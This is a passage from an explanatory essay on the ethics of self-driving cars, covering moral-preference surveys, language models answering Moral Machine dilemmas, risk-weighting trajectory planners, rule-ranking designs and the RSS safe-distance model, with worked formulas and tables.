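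This is a sensible use of a survey, but the researchers also had larger ambitions. They called the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, and hoped that once communities had decided what was right, machines would "unerringly follow these moral preferences". So the critics were answering a proposal that at least some readers could find in the paper.

### Risk and ordinary traffic

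Other researchers have asked people about risks instead of certain deaths. In *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl report a representative survey in Germany. Participants saw interactive pictures of everyday traffic and chose how a driverless car should behave, knowing that its behaviour would change the risk to different road users. How much room to leave a cyclist is a choice of this kind.

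The participants based their choices on more than the likelihood of a collision. They were also willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Krügel and Uhl therefore suggested that the social dilemma may be weaker when people think about risks.

The invented city suggests one reason. A resident who accepts a car that saves the most people takes on an extra risk of 10 in a million a year, which many people might think reasonable. In a question that describes the crash itself, the same resident reads that the car will kill her. Both describe the same policy, but the yearly risk is how it looks to a government or company that has to choose it. However, the German participants faced no real danger, and people's willingness to accept some risk does not establish how much risk a designer may impose.

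Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević moved further from the trolley problem in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, first published in 2023, by proposing to study ordinary decisions, such as whether to stop at a traffic light. Their method uses the agent-deed-consequence model, according to which people judge an event by a combination of the character and intentions of the person who acts, the action, and its result.

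Each of the three elements can be good or bad, so one story has eight versions. In one version, a caring parent driving children to school stops at a red light and arrives safely. In another, an abusive parent runs the light and causes a crash. The other six mix these elements, for example by having the caring parent run the light without hurting anyone. Researchers can then compare people's ratings of all eight to estimate how much each element affects the ratings. Trolley cases make this difficult because they include almost no information about the character of the person at the switch.

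In 2025 Dubljević and other colleagues tested traffic stories of this kind on people with advanced degrees in philosophy. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge actions mainly by their results, by duties or by what a good person would do. The participants nevertheless judged the stories in broadly similar ways, whichever theory they favoured.

This makes it more likely that the stories measure something stable, and it suggests that people can agree about everyday driving without first agreeing on the theory. But it does not show how to apply the results to a car, because the participants judged human drivers, and software has no character or intentions of the ordinary kind. Even if people are more lenient towards a caring parent who runs a red light, a company can't assume they would be as lenient towards its cars.

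### Language models and the same dilemmas

Researchers have also given Moral Machine dilemmas to large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, partly because some developers want to use such models in driving systems. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, wrote out 10,000 dilemmas for three models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They instructed each model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a man, someone with a PhD or a progressive. They then calculated the same nine preferences as in the original study and measured how far apart two sets of answers were:

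distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the nine preferences)

If two sets of preferences differ by 0.1 on every preference, the distance between them is 0.3. Conservative and progressive human players gave very similar answers, but the distance between GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive was 0.48. As a progressive, the model reversed its usual preference for people of high status. The results for Llama 2 are less reliable, because it gave a clear choice in only about 7% of the dilemmas as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person.

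A car that relied on such a model might therefore choose differently after a change in its instructions that had nothing to do with the road. The political differences in the model's answers also seem larger than those between real people, so its answers "as a conservative" are a poor substitute for asking conservatives.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of which car people would buy in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff in simple economic games, and another to also take into account what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions gave answers approving of cars that save more lives, but only the self-interested version's answers showed less willingness to buy one when family members would be riding in it. The original GPT-4o's answers consistently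 put other people first. A language model has no family and never rides in a car, so these answers mainly reflect its training, and a small set of examples was enough to change them.

In the largest of these studies, Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models with the average human player. The models had between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Larger models generally gave more human-like answers, following a rough power law:

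distance from human players ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.10

A model ten times as large was therefore about 21% closer to the human answers, since 10^−0.10 is about 0.79. By the same formula, a model would have to be about 1,000 times as large to halve the distance. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to the human players, especially if they were small. The sizes of the commercial models are outside estimates, because their makers do not publish them.

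A smaller distance does not mean better moral judgement. A model that matched the players perfectly would favour executives over homeless people. A model that ignored age, as the German rules require, but agreed with the players about everything else would have a distance of 0.49. If it also ignored gender, fitness and status, as most people say they want, its distance would be even larger.

The test also leaves out most of driving. In a written dilemma, the model reads who is on the road and what will happen to them, but a car has to work this out from its sensors in a fraction of a second. Takemoto acknowledges that researchers don't yet know whether a smaller distance means better judgement in the real world. A model could agree with the players on all nine preferences and still approach a crossing too fast to stop for a child.

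## How can a driving system share out risk among road users?

In ordinary traffic, a trajectory planner mostly chooses between small risks to different people, which is a different choice from the one in surveys that can show most people want a car to save the larger group. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner whose cost function includes several moral principles, so it applies them on every stretch of road and not only in emergencies. They worked at the Technical University of Munich and drew on the recommendations of a European Commission expert group. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their paper in 2023, and other researchers have since criticised the planner and reused its formulas.

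### From paths to risks

The planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each path would impose on each road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, too risky, and valid.
3. It takes the paths in the best level that contains any, and gives each of them a score.
4. The car starts along the path with the lowest score, and the planner begins again at the next time step.

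Geisslinger's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes paths that cover the next two seconds. They differ in the car's final speed and in how far it ends up to the left or right of its route. Geisslinger tried planning further ahead, but this took more computing time and did not clearly improve the driving.

The planner estimates the probability of a collision from predictions of where other road users will be. A neural network makes these predictions for every tenth of a second, using each road user's recent movements, the surrounding traffic and a map. Each prediction consists of a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The planner then adds up the probability of all the positions in which the other road user would overlap with the car. This accounts for uncertainty about what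 people will do next but not for sensor mistakes, so the planner assigns no risk value to a cyclist whom the cameras have missed.

The planner estimates harm from how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is:

Δv_A = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction gives the larger change in speed to the lighter one. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 m/s hits a cyclist who is riding in the same direction at 5 m/s and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. They approach each other at 9 m/s, so the cyclist's speed changes by about 8.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s.

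A second formula converts this change into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the three constants to American crash records, separately for people inside a vehicle and people without one. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the estimated probability that the person suffers a serious injury or worse. It rises towards 1 as the speed change grows, and it rises sooner for a cyclist than for a driver.

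The researchers made some moral choices in this formula. They left out age and gender, and they declined to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, so a crash that would almost certainly cause a serious injury scores about as high as one that would almost certainly kill. In the records, crashes on the driver's side of a car looked worse than crashes on the other side, because the driver's seat is more often occupied. This bias would have led the planner to treat a front-seat passenger's injuries as less likely than a driver's in the same kind of crash, so the researchers made the two sides symmetrical.

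For each person, the planner takes each moment along the path and multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would cause. The highest result is that person's risk. The planner doesn't add the results together, because they mostly describe the same possible collision, and a sum would count it many times.

### A ceiling on risk

The planner first rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, then compares the rest. In the researchers' example, a car could overtake some cyclists, but doing so is too dangerous, so it has to stay behind them. If every path exceeds the maximum, the planner compares them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and progress, until a valid path appears.

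This ceiling rules out any path with a risk above it as long as the car has a safer one, whereas a weight in the cost function would let a large enough saving in time justify any amount of extra risk. Geisslinger and colleagues compare the ceiling to a speed limit, which also reflects a judgement about how much danger is acceptable in exchange for mobility. They do not propose a figure, but they write that human drivers' present safety record would be a starting point and that the public will probably expect automated cars to be considerably safer.

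### Four principles in one score

For valid paths, the score is the sum of a risk cost, a comfort cost and a mobility cost, which penalises slow progress. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

The preprint prints J_B a second time where the last term should be J_R, but its explanation makes the meaning clear. Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose. The terms are:

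| Term | Calculation | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | sum of everyone's risk ÷ number of road users | more risk to anyone |
| Equality, J_E | sum of the gaps in risk between every pair ÷ number of pairs | unequal risks |
| Worst possible harm, J_M | (largest harm to any one person)^γ | a severe crash, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, J_R | sum of each person's risk × their responsibility r | risk to people who caused the danger |

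The total-risk term is utilitarian, since it lets a benefit to one person outweigh a risk to another. The researchers base the worst-harm term on the ideas of the political philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off people. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, is meant to bring this term closer in size to the others.

The car behind a cyclist shows how the terms interact. The table uses invented risks, in units of 1 in 10,000.

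| Option | Occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Mean risk | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| Move over | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 0.67 |
| Wait behind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Suppose first that the car can't wait. If only total risk counts, the car passes close, because the total is 3.33 for passing close and 3.67 for moving over. If equality counts as much as total risk, passing close scores 8.00 and moving over scores 4.33, so the car moves over and the two people in vehicles take on some of the cyclist's risk.

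Now suppose that moving over makes a head-on crash possible, with a harm of 0.9, while the worst result of passing close is hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.8. The worst-harm term again favours passing close, and it has a much larger effect than the other two terms because it ignores probability. With γ at 1, the 0.1 difference between the two harms equals 1,000 of the table's units, while the other terms together differ by fewer than four.

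A larger exponent may not solve this problem. With γ at 4, a harm of 0.1 shrinks to 0.0001, but 0.9 shrinks only to 0.66 and 0.8 to 0.41, so the difference between the two crashes grows from 0.1 to 0.25. Unless the worst-harm term has a very small weight, it can therefore determine the system's choice whenever somebody could be badly hurt, even if the crash is extremely unlikely.

If the car can wait, everyone's risk falls to 1 in 10,000, but waiting causes delay, so whether the car stays behind the cyclist again depends on the weight given to delay. The real planner plans only two seconds ahead, so it treats driving below a target speed as delay. A ceiling of 3 in 10,000 on any one person's risk would rule out both ways of passing, regardless of the weight given to delay.

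### Giving less weight to people who cause danger

The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person created the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues want it partly for fairness and partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of driverless cars and counting on them to stop. To find out who is responsible, the planner calculates the area that each road user can physically reach while obeying the traffic rules. A cyclist who could be hit only outside this area must have broken a rule. Drivers also carry a small amount of responsibility for the mass of their vehicles, however well they drive. A driver who runs into the car ahead is usually responsible for the collision.

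Responsibility r runs from 0 to just under 1, which is meant to ensure that everyone's risk always counts, but the formula in the preprint doesn't guarantee this. Suppose there are four road users and one of them, a cyclist who ran a red light, has a responsibility of 0.5. The total-risk term adds a quarter of the cyclist's risk, because it divides by four, and the responsibility term subtracts half of it. On these two terms alone, the car's score would improve if it put the cyclist in more danger.

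A small slip in the algebra could have made the car steer towards the person it was supposed only to protect a little less. Geisslinger's dissertation warns about this and fixes it by dividing the responsibility term by the number of road users as well. The formula then subtracts an eighth of the cyclist's risk from a quarter of it, and the remaining eighth still counts in the cyclist's favour.

Even the corrected term has a problem Lawlor raised about blame, which is that a car can't tell why someone broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this and give the example of a person who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. They also leave open how much responsibility each offence should carry.

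### When the principles disagree

According to the summary in Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argued in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

The cyclist example shows that such conflicts are easy to produce. Geisslinger's dissertation has three more, each with two people and two options, and uses them as an argument for combining the principles:

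- Equality alone would choose certain and maximum harm to both people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option has no gap.
- Total risk alone would give one person a 50% chance of maximum harm and the other no risk, when both could instead have a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6.
- Worst harm alone would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of maximum harm to each person.

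In each case the other two principles favour the alternative, so combining all three will often avoid the strange result. This is a good practical defence, because a weighted sum always produces an answer and no single principle can determine that answer alone unless its weight is too large.

It is less convincing as a reply to the philosophical objection. A utilitarian has no reason to accept more total risk for the sake of equality, and Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not single manoeuvres on a road. When the principles conflict, the outcome depends on their weights, which none of the four specifies.

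### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner, which gave equal weight to total risk, equality and worst harm, with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. A selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner did not account for risk at all. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic in Europe, the United States and China, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous.

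Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Their ethical planner put its own car at about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. In the actual collisions, however, the total harm to everyone outside the car was about the same with both planners.

Geisslinger repeated the test for his dissertation with weights from a survey: 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. He also tried each principle alone. The table shows the total harm from all the collisions, counting the greatest possible harm to one road user as 1.

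| Planner | The automated car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

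Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, from 3.41 to 1.50. Harm to the automated car rose by 0.51. Harm to people in other vehicles also rose, from 3.16 to 4.23, an increase that the column for all other road users doesn't show. The planner therefore shifted harm from pedestrians and cyclists to people in vehicles, including vehicles other than the automated car.

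Considering risk at all brought the largest improvement, since even the selfish planner almost halved the total. The extra principles added little. Minimising total risk alone caused less harm overall than the combination, and only slightly more to pedestrians and cyclists (1.58 against 1.50), a difference that a single collision could explain. The planner that considered only the worst possible harm did more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, probably because it avoided severe but unlikely crashes by risking more likely ones.

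The simulation has serious limits. The other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, so a vehicle behind may drive slowly into it when a real driver would have braked. Because only the automated car can avoid a collision in the simulation, the researchers left the responsibility term out of the tests. Many of the scenarios are also much more dangerous than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in the first phase and 50% in the second. Researchers can use the results to compare how much harm planners do in difficult situations, but not to predict how many people a planner would injure in a city.

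Geisslinger also reports that a person watching one scenario could hardly tell the selfish planner from the ethical one, because their paths usually differed only slightly. The effect appeared when he added up the harm from all 2,000 scenarios, so a regulator who watched a few test drives would probably miss it. In a few scenarios, however, the paths chosen under the separate principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

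### Risk as other road users see it

Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the automated car's data. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because the same manoeuvre can look different to another road user. Suppose an automated car overtakes through a slower driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car may calculate a low risk because it has tracked the other vehicle all along, but the other driver didn't see it coming and may feel in danger.

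They describe risk as differing between road users in uncertainty, as in the blind spot, and in severity, since a collision between a car and a truck is worse for the people in the car. They say the Munich planner accounts for neither. This criticism seems right about uncertainty but too harsh about severity, because the harm formula gives the lighter road user a larger change in speed and treats people without a vehicle separately.

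Their own planner can minimise three kinds of risk. The *egoistic* cost counts the risk of each possible collision from the automated car's point of view, the *altruistic* cost counts it from the other road users' points of view, and the *collective* cost is the average of the two:

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested these in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge and 65 on an American motorway. With the collective cost, the automated car faced 7.5 to 8.7% more risk than with the egoistic cost, and the risk to every other road user fell by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic cost performed worst overall. It put the automated car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost did.

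The collective cost didn't always make the car more cautious. In one merging scenario, when the planner assumed the other drivers could predict the car's movements well, the car accelerated into a narrow gap. When it assumed they were less certain, the car slowed down and used a larger gap further back. At the T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of the oncoming traffic, while the collective one stopped and let a vehicle pass.

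These percentages describe estimated risk, which the planner was minimising, not a fall in the number of crashes. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand as low, moderate or high, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. The other vehicles again followed fixed paths and could not react. If surprise makes drivers brake or swerve dangerously, such a simulation can't show the benefit of surprising them less.

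The same study raises a doubt about the Munich results. Tolksdorf and colleagues used Geisslinger's prediction network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first moments. They switched to a simpler method whenever a prediction required too much acceleration. An ethical formula can't correct this kind of error because it uses the predicted probabilities without checking them.

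### Learning to limit risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes EthicAR, a system that learns from experience through reinforcement learning rather than scoring a set of paths. It earns points for keeping up its speed, making progress and reaching its destination, and loses points for leaving the road, colliding or driving jerkily. Every few moments it chooses a target speed and a position on the road, and conventional software steers the car there.

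Risk enters the training separately, as a cost. Li and Okhrin calculate it with the Munich formulas for total risk, equality and worst harm, but leave out responsibility. The system has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. During training, it tries to maximise:

reward − λ × (risk cost − limit)

The number λ sets the penalty for risky driving during training. If the risk is above the limit, the training procedure raises λ, and if it is below the limit, λ can fall. The designers therefore choose how much risk to allow, and training determines how much reward the car must give up to stay within that limit.

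Risk is close to zero for most of a drive, so the system has few chances to learn about danger. Li and Okhrin solved this by more often replaying the moments that the system had predicted badly. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios that the robotaxi company Waymo had recorded in real traffic, and tested it on 75 others.

With the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.099 for a selfish version of EthicAR and 0.398 for a system trained without any risk cost. Results varied a lot, so the advantage over the selfish version is uncertain. The ethical version also put its own car at less risk (0.029 against 0.041), and Li and Okhrin suggest that a car that protects others also protects itself. But with the loosest limit, the selfish version was safer for its own car.

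In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The system without a risk cost tried to overtake and left very little room, while EthicAR stayed behind. The formulas gave no special priority to cyclists, though the reward penalised hitting a pedestrian or cyclist more than hitting a vehicle. The risk cost was not enough by itself to keep the car behind the cyclist. Li and Okhrin also trained two simplified versions of EthicAR with the risk cost, and both made similarly risky attempts to overtake. One lacked the extra replay of badly predicted moments, and the other lacked the part of the network that keeps track of recent events.

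The tests gave the software information that a real car would not have. Li and Okhrin assumed that its sensors always detected nearby traffic correctly. They calculated the risk to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people followed in the recordings, with some random error added, but a real car cannot know those paths in advance.

EthicAR's limit is also weaker than the ceiling in the Munich planner. It applies on average over many moments of driving, so a car could keep within it and still carry out one very dangerous manoeuvre. After training, EthicAR no longer calculates the moral terms when it chooses a path. An engineer can find out why the Munich planner passed close to a cyclist by looking up the score of each path and seeing which term decided the choice. With EthicAR, she could calculate how risky the choice was, but the network contains no weight for equality that she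 could inspect or change, so she would have to retrain it to give equality more weight.

### Who sets the weights?

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the ceiling to a "social consensus" among all road users, and suggest that different countries, or even different individuals, might choose different values. Kirchmair and Paulo likewise argue in their 2025 book, quoted by Hölzer, that "we the people have to decide" such questions. But a buyer who could set the weights could choose the selfish planner, and the free-riding problem that Bonnefon and colleagues described would return.

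Geisslinger tried to find a consensus with an online survey. Participants answered nine questions about two people who faced different risks, judging each case as outside observers. In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person no risk. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the maximum harm, 1.0. The terms of the cost function for the two options are:

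| | Mean risk | Gap | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The two options have the same mean risk, but option B is better for equality by 0.4 and option A is better for worst harm by 0.4. Anyone who chooses A therefore gives more weight to worst harm than to equality. Nine such answers narrow down a person's weights quite closely.

Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who answered too quickly. On average, they gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to worst harm and 11.7% to equality. For 80.6% of them, some set of weights matched all nine answers, compared with about 7% expected if people answered at random. This is fairly good evidence that the three principles describe how people think about such choices.

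The averages are much weaker evidence of a consensus. About 80% of the participants were men, most were in their twenties and most were German. They also disagreed widely, especially about worst harm.

Another problem is that the survey used probabilities such as 20% and 80%, which make risk and harm numbers of similar size. On a road, the risk may be 1 in 10,000 while the possible harm is still close to 1. The same 34.7% would then give the worst-harm term far more influence than the participants intended, unless the exponent γ, which nobody asked them about, happened to correct for it exactly.

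No one asked them about delay either. In the simulations, Geisslinger set the weights for speed, lane position and overall risk by experiment, to get a planner that worked. In the cyclist example, the weight given to each second of delay determined whether the car waited, and the public has had the least influence on that weight.

University researchers produced all the weights in these studies and published their code. No robotaxi company appears to have published the weights in its planner, and a company whose software learned to drive from examples may not have a list of such weights to publish. A cyclist in a city with robotaxis therefore can't look up how the car behind her weighs her risk against its passengers' time.

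## When should a driving system let a traffic rule give way?

A delivery van has stopped in a driverless car's lane, and the car can only get past by crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane. Traffic law often forbids crossing such a line, but many human drivers would look for a gap and go round.

Engineers could program the car never to cross the line. They could also assign a penalty to crossing it, which the planner would weigh against delay and risk, or rank the rules so that a higher one always overrides a lower one. The table compares these designs using invented numbers. In the penalty design, each second of delay adds 1 point, crossing the line adds 60, and crossing in front of steady oncoming traffic adds another 300 for the risk. The ranking puts avoiding collisions first, keeping traffic moving second and the line third.

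| Situation | Strict obedience | Free trade-off | Ranked rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van leaves in 20 seconds, other lane empty | wait | wait (20 is less than 60) | cross |
| Van stays 10 minutes, other lane empty | wait | cross (600 is more than 60) | cross |
| Van stays 10 minutes, steady oncoming traffic | wait | cross (600 is more than 360) | wait |

Each design gives at least one answer that many drivers would reject. The car that always obeys traffic rules waits ten minutes beside an empty lane, the car that weighs trade-offs drives into oncoming traffic to save time, and the car that follows a ranking breaks the law to save 20 seconds.

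### Limits and prices

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine limits with prices. They are engineers at Stanford, and they start from optimal control, a method in which software picks the steering, braking and throttle that minimise a cost function. For a car following a path, their function is:

J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle)

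A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path. Gerdes and Thornton compare weighing results in this way to consequentialism, the view that an action's results make it right or wrong. They compare constraints, which are fixed limits like the Munich planner's ceiling on risk, to the view that some duties hold regardless of results.

Gerdes and Thornton prefer a constraint against collisions, which protects pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then objects. To follow it, the car has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of it, but it doesn't have to estimate injuries. A designer could instead do without constraints by giving a collision a million times the weight of a sharp turn of the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such lopsided weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme steering.

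Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint. Engineers therefore use "soft" constraints, which the car normally obeys but can break when it has to. Each violation carries a very high penalty, and the sizes of these penalties determine which constraint gives way first.

Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating traffic laws as costs from the start, because human drivers already do. People drive slightly over the speed limit, roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to pass double-parked vehicles. Google's early driverless cars had trouble at four-way junctions because they waited for other drivers to stop completely.

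In their simulations, an obstacle blocked one lane of a two-lane road with a shoulder. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car stopped and, together with the obstacle, formed a larger obstacle for the traffic behind. When the penalty for crossing the left boundary was low, as in a zone where overtaking is legal, the car went round on the left, which the constraint against collisions allowed only if nothing was coming. Where the car can't see far enough ahead, the designers can keep that penalty high and let the car use the shoulder.

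In the van case, this design would wait out a 20-second delay, cross into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a ten-minute one, and stay out of that lane when oncoming traffic is steady. It seems the most sensible of the options so far. Its decisions still depend on how heavily the software penalises crossing the line and, since predictions are never certain, on how small a chance of collision it treats as zero.

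### Laws with room for interpretation

Gerdes later took a stricter view in a project with the car maker Ford. The project began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving, according to *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Stanford HAI's interview with him. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) answered in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that a car may break an explicit traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only if no lawful action would work and obeying would do more harm. It may not endanger a third person in the process.

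A parked van poses no imminent risk of collision, so a car must wait behind it if the law clearly forbids crossing the centre line. But some laws allow drivers to cross into the oncoming lane to avoid an "obstruction". D'Amato and colleagues would let the software treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when this is reasonably safe. Whether a car may pass the van could therefore depend on which American state it is in.

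They defend this strictness partly on democratic grounds. If driverless cars obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing the code, which works less reliably with human drivers. A developer who thinks a rule does nothing for safety should raise it with regulators, but until they act, the cars must keep following the rule and traffic behind the van has to wait.

Lawmakers can also decide in advance which traffic rules allow exceptions. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes a consultation by Britain's Law Commission on whether automated vehicles should sometimes mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. For speeding, the commission suggested a tolerance like the one British police generally use, 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. A car could then drive at 35 mph where the limit is 30.

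### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used for driverless cars at the company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule gives every possible course of events a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest amount by which the car exceeds it, so a car that has to speed will do so briefly and by as little as possible.

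The ranking is a partial order, which means that designers may leave some pairs of rules unranked. The software compares two paths as follows:

Path X is at least as good as path Y if, for every rule that X breaks more severely than Y does, Y breaks some higher-ranked rule more severely than X does.

One of the paper's examples applies when a van leaves a narrow gap inside the lane. The most important rule is not to get stuck. Below it are two rules that the designers have not ranked against each other: stay inside the lane, and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The least important rule is to take a short path. In the table, 1 means that the path breaks the rule.

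| Path | Gets stuck | Crosses the line | Too close to the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up to the van and stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line slightly | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line by more | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Any way of passing the van is better than stopping behind it, because getting stuck breaks the most important rule. Crossing the lane line slightly is better than crossing it by more, because the path is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should cross the line or squeeze past within its lane, since crossing breaks the lane rule and squeezing past breaks the distance rule. If the designers rank the lane rule higher, the car squeezes past, which is dangerous for a van driver who opens the door. The car crosses the line if they rank the distance rule higher.

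If the van fills the whole lane, the car can't pass within the lane, so it crosses out of it under either ranking. To make it wait, the designers would have to rank staying in the lane above not getting stuck. They would also put a rule against collisions at the top, so that the car waits when a vehicle is coming the other way.

Censi and colleagues see the unranked pairs as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. They prove that a manufacturer can add priorities between unranked rules, or add new rules at the bottom, without reversing any preference already in the rulebook. A regulator that ranked avoiding collisions above obeying lane markings could therefore rely on that ranking in every manufacturer's version, provided the software followed it.

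The weakness of a ranking is that it doesn't weigh the size of one violation against the size of another. If avoiding delay ranks above staying behind the line, the car will cross the line to save one second. Designers can prevent this by scoring only delays longer than a minute, but then somebody has to choose that threshold. Censi and colleagues also allow designers to merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which brings back the numerical trade-offs that a ranking was meant to avoid.

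Another of their examples ranks collisions by fault. A car can't stop in time to avoid an obstacle in its lane, and crossing the line would mean hitting an oncoming vehicle. If the rule against causing a collision ranks above the rule against being in a collision that someone else causes, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. This seems right if the obstacle is a cardboard box. But applied strictly, the same ranking would make a car accept a severe crash caused by another driver to avoid causing a scratch itself.

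### A safe distance and who is to blame

Software that ranks collisions by fault needs a definition of fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. RSS turns a few common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "do not cut in recklessly", into mathematics.

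For one car following another, the model assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may even be speeding up during that moment, before it brakes too. The smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the smallest safe gap is zero.

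Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², it must keep this distance:

7 + 0.25 + 28.125 − 12.25 = 23.1 metres

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the distance is much shorter:

7 + 0.25 + 18.75 − 12.25 = 13.8 metres

With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,790 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,690 at the shorter one. But if the road is wet and a car keeping the shorter distance can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 31 km/h.

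The distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If the rear car has to allow for a front car that stops instantly, the last term disappears and the distance rises from 23.1 to 35.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads and for automated cars.

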